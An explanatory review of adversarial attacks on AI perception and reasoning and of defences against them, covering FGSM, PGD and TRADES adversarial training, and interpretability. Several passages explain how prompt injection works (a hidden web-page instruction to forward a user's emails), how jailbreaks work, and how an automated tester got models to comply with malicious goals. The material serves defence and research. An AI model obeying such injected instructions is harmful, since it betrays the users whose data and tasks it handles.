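# Adversarial training, interpretability and explainability as defences against attacks on AI perception and reasoning

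## What are perception attacks and cognition attacks?

A perception attack alters the input of an AI system so that the system misreads what is there. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can cause a car's vision software to report a yield sign. A cognition attack targets how a system interprets its instructions, reasons or pursues its goals. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction for an AI assistant to forward its user's emails. An assistant that obeys has read the page correctly, but is wrong to follow the instruction.

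Developers have three main defences against such attacks. In adversarial training, they train a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. In explainability, they try to identify which parts of an input produced a given output. In interpretability, they study or change the numbers that a model computes on the way to its output.

### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a long arithmetical formula with adjustable numbers called weights. An image enters the formula as a list of numbers. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, the list has 150,528 entries, three for each pixel. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. The results, called activations,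 are the input to the next layer. The last layer produces one score for each possible label, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities, such as 0.9 for "stop sign" and 0.04 for "yield sign".

During training, the loss measures how wrong such an answer is. It is often the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61. The training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss. To decide which way to adjust each weight, it computes a gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased.

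Anyone with access to the network can run the same calculation with the weights fixed and the input free to vary. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input states how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased. The individual entries are usually tiny. Suppose that they average 0.001 in size. Moving one pixel value by 0.01 then changes the loss by 0.00001, which is nothing. But an attacker can move all 150,528 values by 0.01 at once, each in whichever direction makes the loss rise, and the small effects add up:

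new loss ≈ old loss + 0.01 × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 0.11 + 1.51 ≈ 1.61

The probability of "stop sign" has fallen from 0.9 to 0.2. The average of 0.001 is a made-up example, and the sum assumes the loss changes in a straight line, which is only roughly right for small steps. But the arithmetic shows why a change too faint to see can overturn a confident answer. Random noise of the same strength would do far less, because its effects would mostly cancel out.

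*Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, a review by Radanliev, Santos and Maple published in Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence in February 2026, applies such a step to a photograph of a Labrador, using a small image classifier called MobileNetV2. Shifting every pixel value by 0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1, was enough to change the network's top label. The example is a single picture, presented as an illustration of well-known behaviour rather than as a new result.

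An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, traces attacks of this kind back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed in 2004 by adversarial examples against spam filters. It dates the first effective gradient-based method for producing them against neural networks to 2013. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon after a change no viewer would notice.

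### What the attacker knows and may change

We can only judge whether a model resists adversarial examples relative to a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. For the stop sign, the threat model might be that the attacker has never seen the car's software, can alter only the surface of the sign, and wants the car to read it as anything other than "stop".

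Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design of the network but not its weights. Few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial system, but researchers assume it to test the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues also count knowledge of the defences as part of white-box access. An attack designed with a particular defence in mind is called adaptive.

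Evidence suggests that keeping a model's weights secret is not enough to protect it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker can also build a substitute model, prepare adversarial examples on it and try them on the real target. Many of these also fool the target, apparently because different networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between labels.

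A threat model usually limits what the attacker may change with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest alteration allowed. A norm measures the size of an alteration by turning a list of changes into a single number. Most of the literature uses one of two norms. For example, an attacker might change the four pixels of an image by +3, −4, 0 and 0 grey levels.

- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 4.
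- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(9 + 16) = 5.

The L-infinity and L2 norms can give very different measures of the same change to a real image. A common L-infinity budget is 8/255, which lets an attacker shift every pixel value by up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, shifting all 150,528 values of the earlier picture by that much gives an L2 norm of about 12. Changing one value from darkest to brightest gives an L2 norm of only 1 but exceeds the L-infinity budget by a factor of about thirty. An L2 budget of 1 would therefore allow that single large change but rule out the small shift across the whole picture, which the L-infinity budget allows.

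The stickers on the stop sign exceed any small budget of either kind because they replace hundreds of pixels outright. A slight rotation also exceeds such a budget, and Radanliev and colleagues point out that a network hardened against pixel noise can still fail when the image rotates by two degrees. Attackers outside the laboratory seldom consider norms at all. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, where researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. Norms make defences measurable and proofs possible, but a claim of robustness within ε covers only changes within ε.

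### Three layers

An AI agent works in a loop, whereas an image classifier only assigns a label. The agent takes in observations, decides what to do, acts, and observes the consequences. Radanliev and colleagues group attacks on agents by the layer of this loop that each attack targets.

Perception attacks distort what the agent observes. The stickers are an example. In one version, they make traffic-sign classifiers misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign over a 15-metre approach and at viewing angles of up to 30 degrees to either side.

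The cognitive layer contains the agent's model of the world and its estimates of which actions are worth taking. One attack on this layer is reward manipulation. Many agents learn from a numerical reward. If a delivery robot keeps learning while in service, an attacker who can falsify its reward signal can teach it to prefer the wrong route, even though its cameras are working correctly.

Executive attacks occur after an agent has made its decision. An agent usually acts through other software, and an attacker can interfere with its instructions on the way. For instance, a malicious wrapper between the agent and a payment service could change the agent's order for a £10 refund to £1,000. The agent's perception and reasoning have not failed, so better training would not prevent the fraud and inspecting the model would not reveal it. The remedy is to secure the channel through which the agent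 acts.

The loop also makes errors harder to bound. If an agent misreads an input, the error affects its next decision, which affects what it observes next. Limiting how much an attacker can change one input therefore does little to limit where the agent ends up after fifty steps. Radanliev and colleagues conclude that a threat model for agents has to cover sequences of inputs and their effects.

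Researchers have documented attacks on the perceptual layer extensively, on standard datasets and over more than a decade. There is less evidence for the other two layers. Radanliev and colleagues present cognitive and executive risks as hypotheses that follow from how agents are built, supported by reinforcement-learning theory and case studies. They note that the field lacks standard benchmarks for attacks on long-range planning or changing goals. Their list of cognitive attacks also includes goal misgeneralisation, even though it can happen without an attacker. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but departs from the intended one elsewhere.

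Researchers have repeatedly measured attacks on how language models follow instructions, however, so "hypothesis" is too weak a word for this large group of attacks on reasoning. The same review reports some of the results. In one 2025 study it cites, an automated testing system called MAD-MAX got GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro to comply with 97% of a set of malicious goals, using an average of about 11 queries per goal. Those models are no longer current, so the figure does not describe today's systems, but it does show that researchers can test cognition attacks in controlled experiments. The attacks that remain conjectural are mostly those that slowly corrupt plans and goals over many steps.

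### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

These attacks exploit how a language model handles text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The layers of the network process these lists together, so the activations at each position reflect the tokens before it. The model uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the model runs once for each token in the reply.

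A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of any web page it has fetched as a single sequence of tokens. Nothing in its computation forces it to treat some tokens as instructions and others as information. Training can teach it to make this distinction most of the time, but an attacker can look for inputs on which it fails.

A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or a document, divert it from its user's task. Unlike a jailbreak, an injection typically comes from a third party, and the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues warn that if the model is running an agent with access to files and tools, an injection can lead it to execute the attacker's code or send out private data.

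Not everyone draws this line in the same place. Vassilev and colleagues call prompt injection "direct" when the user supplies the hostile instructions and "indirect" when they come from elsewhere. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, observe that "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" often name the same attack, the first by its result and the second by its mechanism. They use only "prompt injection". A reported success rate for "prompt injection" may therefore refer to either threat, depending on who reports it.

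Images can also carry such attacks. A vision-language model converts a picture into lists of numbers like those that stand for text tokens, and its language layers process the picture and text in a single sequence. Suppose an attacker faintly alters a photograph that a user then asks the model to describe. If the alteration makes the model mistake a dog for a cat, this is a familiar perception attack. But the attacker could instead choose an alteration that makes the model ignore the user's question and follow some other instruction. The pixels change no more than before, and a person still sees the same dog, but the model now fails to handle its instructions correctly, so an attack that enters through perception has become an attack on reasoning. Kiribuchi and colleagues list published prompt injections against models that take images as well as text.

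Pixel values can shift by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow a gradient directly when altering an image, whereas text changes only by whole tokens. A model trained to resist hostile wording may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks through images.

### Explainability and interpretability

Explainability, in the narrower sense, covers methods that account for a single output, usually by scoring the parts of the input. For the altered stop sign, such a method might return a heatmap that highlights the stickers as contributing most to the answer "yield". Interpretability is the study of what a model's activations represent and how they produce its behaviour. An interpretability researcher would look for a pattern of activations that represents "octagon" and check whether it weakens when the stickers are added.

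Usage varies, and many writers treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Kiribuchi and colleagues use the phrase "interpretability malfunction" for an attack that tampers with heatmaps, which the narrower usage would class as a failure of explainability. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines neither word. Radanliev and colleagues link both to the cognitive layer in their maps of research keywords, but do not distinguish between them. The distinction matters for defence because the two kinds of method provide different evidence. The heatmap shows which part of the picture caused the error, but not what the network represented the stickers as.

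## Why are adversarial training and interpretability seen as defences of an AI's reasoning?

Researchers first developed adversarial training to stop image classifiers from misreading altered pictures, a problem of perception. Yet Radanliev and colleagues assign it, along with explainability and interpretability, to the cognitive layer, where an AI agent reasons and weighs its actions. Their evidence is a bibliometric map, a diagram showing which keywords appear together in published papers.

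### How a keyword map is made

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications. One of its methods, co-word analysis, assumes that two keywords are related if the same papers tend to use both. *Co-word maps of biotechnology* (Rip and Courtial, 1984) applied it to ten years of articles from a leading biotechnology journal. *Co-word analysis as a tool for describing the network of interactions* (Callon, Courtial and Laville, 1991) used it to study how basic and technological research on polymers were connected.

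A program first counts how many papers carry each keyword and how many carry each pair. Raw counts favour common words, so the program usually corrects for them. One standard correction is:

link strength = (papers with both keywords)² ÷ (papers with the first × papers with the second)

Suppose a collection of 1,000 papers has 40 with the keyword "explainability", 50 with "interpretability" and 500 with "deep learning". If 20 papers have both "explainability" and "interpretability", the link strength is 20² ÷ (40 × 50) = 0.20. If 25 papers have both "explainability" and "deep learning", the link strength is 25² ÷ (40 × 500) ≈ 0.03. More papers share the second pair, but half the collection has the keyword "deep learning", so about 20 of the 40 explainability papers would have it by chance.

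The program then groups strongly linked keywords into clusters, also called themes. A thematic map positions each theme by its density and centrality. Density measures the links between keywords within the theme, and centrality measures their links to keywords in other themes. If "explainability", "interpretability" and "heatmap" form a theme, with links of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12 between them, the density, as an average, is 0.16. If their only links to other themes are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the centrality, as a sum, is 0.06. Programs scale these figures in different ways.

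Two lines, usually drawn near the middle of the range of themes, divide the map into quarters, so a theme's quarter depends partly on what else is in the collection. The same explainability papers could look peripheral in a collection about attacks and central in one about medical diagnosis.

### The map of research on attacks

On 22 October 2025, Radanliev and colleagues ran two searches of the Web of Science Core Collection, a database of academic publications. A search for adversarial attacks on agentic AI returned 101 records, and one for adversarial attacks on artificial intelligence returned 973. Their thematic map of the larger set placed the main themes as follows.

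| | Low centrality | High centrality |
|---|---|---|
| **High density** | Niche: explainability, interpretability | Motor: deep learning, adversarial attacks, artificial intelligence, classification |
| **Low density** | Emerging or declining: adversarial AI, adversarial training | Basic: edge computing |

According to this map, papers on explainability and interpretability share many keywords with one another but few with the rest of the literature on attacks. Radanliev and colleagues describe the two topics as specialised and well developed. Papers on adversarial training are weakly linked both to one another and to the rest of the literature, and Radanliev and colleagues describe the topic as growing rapidly but not yet consolidated.

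They then match themes to the layers of an agent. They assign deep learning, adversarial attacks and cybersecurity mainly to perception, and autonomous systems and decision-making to the executive layer, which carries out the agent's decisions. They assign adversarial training, interpretability and explainability to the cognitive layer, describing them as "attempts to secure internal reasoning processes and improve model self-awareness".

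For the smaller set, about agents, they used two other techniques. Factorial analysis places keywords on a plane so that those from similar papers lie close together. A dendrogram is a tree that joins the most similar keywords first and the least similar last. In the dendrogram, "adversarial training" is close to "deep neural networks" and "defence mechanisms", while "autonomy", "decision-making" and "reinforcement learning agents" have smaller branches of their own.

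### From shared keywords to secured reasoning

A link between keywords shows that papers discuss two subjects together, but not what the papers found. If ten papers carried both "adversarial training" and "reasoning", the link would be equally strong whether all of them found that the training protected a model's reasoning or all found that it failed.

A link also doesn't show whether a method is used for attack or defence. Radanliev and colleagues themselves describe an attack that uses a saliency map, a kind of heatmap, to choose which pixels to alter. A paper about that attack could strengthen the link between explanations and attacks without containing any defence. The term "deep learning" doesn't reliably indicate perception either, since language models are also deep networks.

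Explainability's position on the map is, if anything, evidence against the inference. If researchers routinely used explanations to stop attacks, we would expect the explainability keywords to have strong links to the rest of the literature on attacks, but the links are weak. This does not refute the inference, because a new and promising defence could also have weak links.

The thematic map also comes from the general search, not the search about agents, although the inference is about how agents reason. In the dendrogram for agents, adversarial training is close to neural network terms and separate from decision-making, which is where one would expect to find a defence of perception.

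The argument is also somewhat circular. Radanliev and colleagues say that their three-layer scheme draws directly on the bibliometric findings, and later that these findings reinforce the scheme. Because the findings helped to produce the scheme, they cannot independently confirm it.

Their labels are also inconsistent. They call interpretability and explainability "niche" when they describe the map but "emerging" when they match themes to layers. They list adversarial training among the high-centrality themes in their account of methods but place it in a low-centrality quarter in their analysis. The journal's description of the map labels the quarter they call "emerging" as "Emerging/Declining", because a theme can have weak links when it is new or when researchers are abandoning it. A map of a single period cannot show which is true, so the claim of rapid growth needs other evidence.

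Measurements of defences test the inference more directly, and those that Radanliev and colleagues report do not support it. Their comparison of six defences, including adversarial training, uses only image datasets, so its figures concern perception. They give a figure for only one defence of a language model, a separate "safety sentinel" module that checks each response for signs that an injected instruction has taken effect. In the study they cite, the module cut the success of prompt injections by more than 70% and added about 300 milliseconds per query. It is neither adversarial training nor a method of explaining or interpreting the model.

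A better argument than one based on keywords is that both methods reach the computation that a cognition attack exploits, whereas a filter on incoming text does not. Adversarial training changes a network's weights, and a language model uses the same weights to read an instruction and to decide how to respond. Interpretability methods examine the activations between those two steps. Both are therefore plausible defences of reasoning, but to find out whether they work, researchers have to run the same attacks with and without the defence, and then try adaptive attacks.

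### What the searches left out

Neither of the two searches used to build the map included the terms "jailbreak" or "prompt injection". Papers on these attacks do not always use the phrase "adversarial attack", so the map may under-represent the research most directly relevant to reasoning.

Radanliev and colleagues also carried out a separate literature review, but its totals do not add up. They found 612 records in databases and 48 through other sources, such as Google Scholar and preprint servers. Removing 312 duplicates from these 660 records should leave 348, but they report screening 300. They seem to have subtracted the duplicates from the 612 database records alone and left out the other 48. This does not affect the map, which is based on the later searches. But the missing records are from the sources most likely to contain recent work on language models, though Radanliev and colleagues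 added some of that work through extra searches in March 2025.

### A map of AI safety research

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) used a different search and got different results. It searched two databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. Screening left 383 papers. The search ended on 1 November 2023, so it missed most of the research on attacks against current language models.

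They mapped terms from titles and abstracts, keeping those that occurred at least ten times, and found four clusters:

- The largest cluster contains concerns about people and society, such as trust, accountability and health.
- A second covers safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error under constraints.
- A third covers supervised learning, mainly the accuracy of classifiers on noisy data.
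- The last covers adversarial attacks and defences, especially for deep neural networks, and includes adversarial training.

Here, attack and defence form a separate field from the study of how agents choose actions. This fits the dendrogram of Radanliev and colleagues better than it fits their inference.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risk each addressed. They classed work that uses adversarial examples in training under adversarial attacks, but interpretability under "lack of monitoring", the risk that people cannot see what a system is doing. On this view, interpretability is chiefly a tool for oversight and would be useful even if nobody were attacking the system. But this classification was the judgement of two readers, and the clusters do not show whether it is right. For example, a monitor that detects a model following a hidden instruction would fit under either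 heading.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude from their map that AI safety is a natural extension of older engineering work on safety. This conclusion is open to the same objection as inferring a defence from keywords, because shared vocabulary can suggest a common approach but only a closer comparison of methods can establish it.

### The balance of attack and defence papers

The literature behind these maps contains more papers on attacks than on defences. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) classified the papers cited by 16 surveys of AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, he counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang writes that 11 of the 16 surveys cite more attack papers than defence papers, but the paper's table gives 12.

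The overall ratio depends heavily on which surveys are in the sample. Before Zhang removed duplicates, one survey of certified robustness (proofs that a model resists small changes) supplied 162 of the 563 defence citations. One survey of black-box attacks supplied 172 of the 787 attack citations. Most of the surveys that lean towards defence are about a defensive method, so their balance reflects their subject.

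The imbalance is greatest in computer vision. Among the cited papers from CVPR, a leading vision conference, attacks outnumber defences by 4.6 to 1, while at NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference, defences are slightly more common. For language models, the ratio ranges from 0.8 to 5.1 attack papers per defence paper across four surveys in a further set that Zhang examined.

This balance affects how we should read a keyword map. Researchers often test a new attack on an adversarially trained model because it is harder to attack. Their paper may then carry the keyword "adversarial training" while reporting a way to defeat that defence. The more attack papers a collection contains, the less we can assume that a defence mentioned in it worked.

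Zhang argues that the imbalance comes partly from unequal standards of proof. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one model under favourable conditions, whereas a defence must work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Zhang also considers the objection that a young field should study attacks first, because nobody can design good defences against threats they do not understand. He replies that the gap opened around 2016 and widened as the field grew, whereas we would expect it to narrow if the focus on attacks were only an early phase.

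Another objection is that companies may have working defences that they never publish. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas, and a count of papers cannot rule it out. The count also covers only papers cited in surveys, not everything researchers produced. It is therefore evidence of what the public literature emphasises, but provides little evidence of how well deployed systems are protected.

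### What keyword maps are good for

A keyword map helps people choose a research question without first reading all 973 papers. It gives them an overview, suggests search terms and shows which subjects researchers seldom discuss together. For example, the low centrality of explainability is a good reason to check whether researchers who study explanations and those who study attacks are ignoring each other's work. The small number of records about agents suggests a gap in the literature, although some papers on the subject may use other words.

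Researchers can also track how a field changes by drawing a map for each period. Radanliev and colleagues could divide their 973 records by publication year and see whether adversarial training gains or loses links over time, which would show whether the theme is emerging or declining.

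## How does adversarial training work?

The main methods of adversarial training date from 2014 to 2019, and researchers still build on them.

### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim as a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is an image and y is its correct label.
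- δ (delta) is a perturbation, a list of changes with one entry for each pixel value.
- S is the set of perturbations within the budget ε.
- θ (theta) stands for the network's weights.
- L is the loss.
- E is the expected value, in practice the average over the training images.

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding, for fixed weights, the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most. The developer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible. The maximization is on the inside because the attacker moves second and can fit a different perturbation to each image after seeing the weights.

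Training on random noise instead of adversarial examples would replace the maximum with an average, which takes much less computation but hardly works. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared the two methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Networks trained on two kinds of random noise still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, but one trained on adversarial examples misclassified only 17.9%. The attack was weak by later standards, so the last figure overstates how well the defence works, but training on noise failed even against this attack.

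### One training step

No known method finds the exact maximum for a large network in reasonable time, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry and colleagues used the following steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale:

1. Take a clean image and shift each pixel value by a random amount within the budget.
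2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move each value by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Project the image back into the budget, by returning any value that is now more than 8 from its original to exactly 8 away.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has taken seven steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed image and the original label, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

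Suppose that a pixel value is 100, so the budget allows anything from 92 to 108. The random shift puts it at 105. If a higher value raises the loss, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection returns to 108. Other pixels are moving too, so the gradient for this one may then change sign, and the next step would take it down to 106. (The attack climbs the loss despite its name, which comes from treating it as descent on the negative of the loss.)

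Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so it isn't obvious that step 5 lowers the worst-case loss. By Danskin's theorem, it does if the loss is smooth and the perturbation is exactly the worst one. Neither condition quite holds here, because replacing negative sums with zero puts kinks in the loss and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiment, and found that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

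They also checked whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations. For each of several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that a gradient-based attacker would not do much better, but it cannot rule out a rare perturbation that is far worse, so a low loss under PGD does not prove robustness.

The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the task from clean images.

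### A linear example

A linear classifier shows what this training changes. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The margin is the total in favour of the correct label, so the classifier is right when the margin is positive. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. In this example, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, the clean margin is 0.9, and ε is 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

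The worst perturbation shifts every input by ε against the sign of its weight. Each shift lowers the margin by only about 0.0003, but together they lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.964

The margin falls to 0.9 − 0.964 = −0.064, and the decision flips. Goodfellow and colleagues measured the same effect in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the full range, although the digits stayed readable.

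The training has to change which inputs the classifier relies on, because making all the weights smaller shrinks the margin along with the damage. Suppose that 300 strong inputs contribute 0.002 each to the margin, 0.6 in total, and the other 2,772 faint inputs share the remaining 0.3, about 0.0001 each. The attacker can take 0.0003 from each input's contribution. After the attack, the strong inputs still support the correct answer, but the faint ones count against it. Setting the faint inputs' weights to zero gives the last row of this table.

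| Weights | Clean margin | Worst damage | Margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at ±0.01 | 0.900 | 0.964 | −0.064 |
| All halved | 0.450 | 0.482 | −0.032 |
| Faint inputs at zero | 0.600 | 0.094 | 0.506 |

Adversarial training moves the weights in this direction by itself. In ordinary training on this image, each update increases the size of a weight in proportion to how strongly its input favours the correct label. This strength is the input's contribution divided by the size of its weight. It is 0.2 for a strong input and about 0.011 for a faint one, so both weights grow. In adversarial training, the attack first subtracts ε, about 0.031, from each strength. This leaves about 0.169 for the strong input, whose weight still grows, and about −0.020 for the faint input, whose weight shrinks until it reaches zero.

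However, the margin on clean images has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. The faint inputs carried real evidence, and without it the classifier will make more mistakes on clean images whose strong inputs point to the wrong class.

This resembles an older technique called L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the adversarial penalty acts on the margin inside the loss, so it fades once the classifier is confident even under attack, while L1 weight decay continues to penalise the weights. On MNIST, they got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 left their network with more than 5% error on the training images.

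### One-step training and its collapse

The attack on the linear classifier took one step, because its gradient is the same everywhere. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies that step to any network:

perturbation = ε × sign of the gradient of the loss with respect to x

They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. If so, one step should work nearly as well as many. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, because it found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. One step can therefore miss the worst perturbation, and training can make it land even further from the worst case.

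Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked this on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. For about 23 epochs (passes through the training images), FGSM training produced a moderately robust network. Then, within a single epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have thought the defence had greatly improved.

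FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image. Training can therefore lower the loss by curving the loss surface around each image so that this gradient no longer leads to a harmful perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this curvature by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before a collapse, a few of the one-step perturbations already lower the loss they are supposed to raise.

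In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting and proposed a simple remedy, starting the single step from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 44%, and to 46% with a slightly longer step. They suggested that the random start worked by exposing the network to more varied perturbations.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested and rejected that explanation. They restricted a ten-step attack to perturbations that change every pixel by exactly ε, which removes the variety, and robust accuracy stayed at about 50%. They concluded that a random start helps by making the average perturbation smaller, which keeps it where a straight-line approximation holds. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did equally well. Even with random starts, training collapsed at ε = 10/255.

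Their own fix, GradAlign, penalises gradients at nearby points that point in different directions. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. *SORA* (2026) describes many later fixes, including methods that adjust the step size during training. Researchers still don't agree on why the collapse happens. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. On this view, the one-step perturbation is the trigger, which would explain why accuracy under FGSM rises so sharply.

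### The cost of the inner steps

Ordinary training computes one gradient per image in each epoch. Training with seven-step PGD computes eight (seven for the attack and one to update the weights), and training with FGSM, which takes one step, computes two. PGD should therefore take about four times as long per epoch as FGSM. Wong and colleagues report about that ratio on CIFAR-10, with 105 seconds per epoch for PGD and 25 for FGSM.

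In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) reduced the computation needed for adversarial training. One backward pass through a network can give the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. Their method uses these to update the perturbation and the weights at the same time, and repeats this several times on the same batch of images. They report training 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods.

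Wong and colleagues then compared all three methods after speeding each up with general techniques such as lower-precision arithmetic. To reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, FGSM with random starts took 6 minutes, while PGD and "free" training each took about 17. The original PGD code, with a different network, took 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the speedup therefore did not come from the choice of attack. Wong and colleagues describe one-step training as being as effective as PGD, but in their longer runs PGD reached 50.7% robust accuracy and FGSM only 46.1%.

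### TRADES

The objective of Mądry and colleagues trains only on perturbed images and has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a method called TRADES that does. It starts from a division of the errors under attack into two kinds:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

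Natural errors are images that the network gets wrong without an attack. Boundary errors are images that it gets right, but that lie close enough to the boundary between labels for an allowed perturbation to change the label it assigns. If a network misclassifies 15 of 100 clean images and an attacker can make it misclassify another 35, its robust error is 50%.

TRADES has a term for each kind:

loss on the clean image + (1/λ) × largest difference between the predictions for the clean and perturbed images

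The difference is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes it. This measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. PGD searches for the perturbation that makes it largest. The search has to start slightly away from the clean image, where the divergence and its gradient are both zero.

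The parameter 1/λ sets how strongly training penalises unstable predictions. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 and tested the models with a 20-step PGD attack, with perturbations limited to about 8/255.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first increase raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4, while the second raises robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, a much easier task, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of settings.

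Zhang and colleagues also construct a case in which the conflict is unavoidable. They divide a line into stretches of length ε and give them alternating labels. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no errors without an attack, but an attacker can push any point into a stretch with the other label, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label has 50% error with or without an attack. However, the perturbation in this example changes the true label, whereas a faint change to a photograph of a dog does not. The accuracies in the table are better evidence that the trade-off affects real images.

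### Robust overfitting

Developers usually train an ordinary network for as long as is practical, because accuracy on new images tends to keep improving or at least hold steady. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that during adversarial training a network can get worse at resisting attacks on new images while still getting better at resisting them on its training images. This is called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the robust error on test images fell to 43.2% soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on perturbed training images was still falling. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, robust test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5% with ε = 4/255.

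Robust overfitting is gradual and also affects multi-step training, so it is a separate problem from the sudden collapse of one-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a network protected from the collapse by GradAlign still lost a little robustness with longer training. But the two problems may have a common cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes both to the network losing features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

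The standard remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that was most robust during training. Goodfellow and colleagues used it as early as 2014, after noticing that error on adversarial examples kept changing when error on clean examples was flat. Rice and colleagues also tried penalising large weights, altering the training images in several ways, and adding unlabelled images. Only adding unlabelled images did better than early stopping, and only at some points in training.

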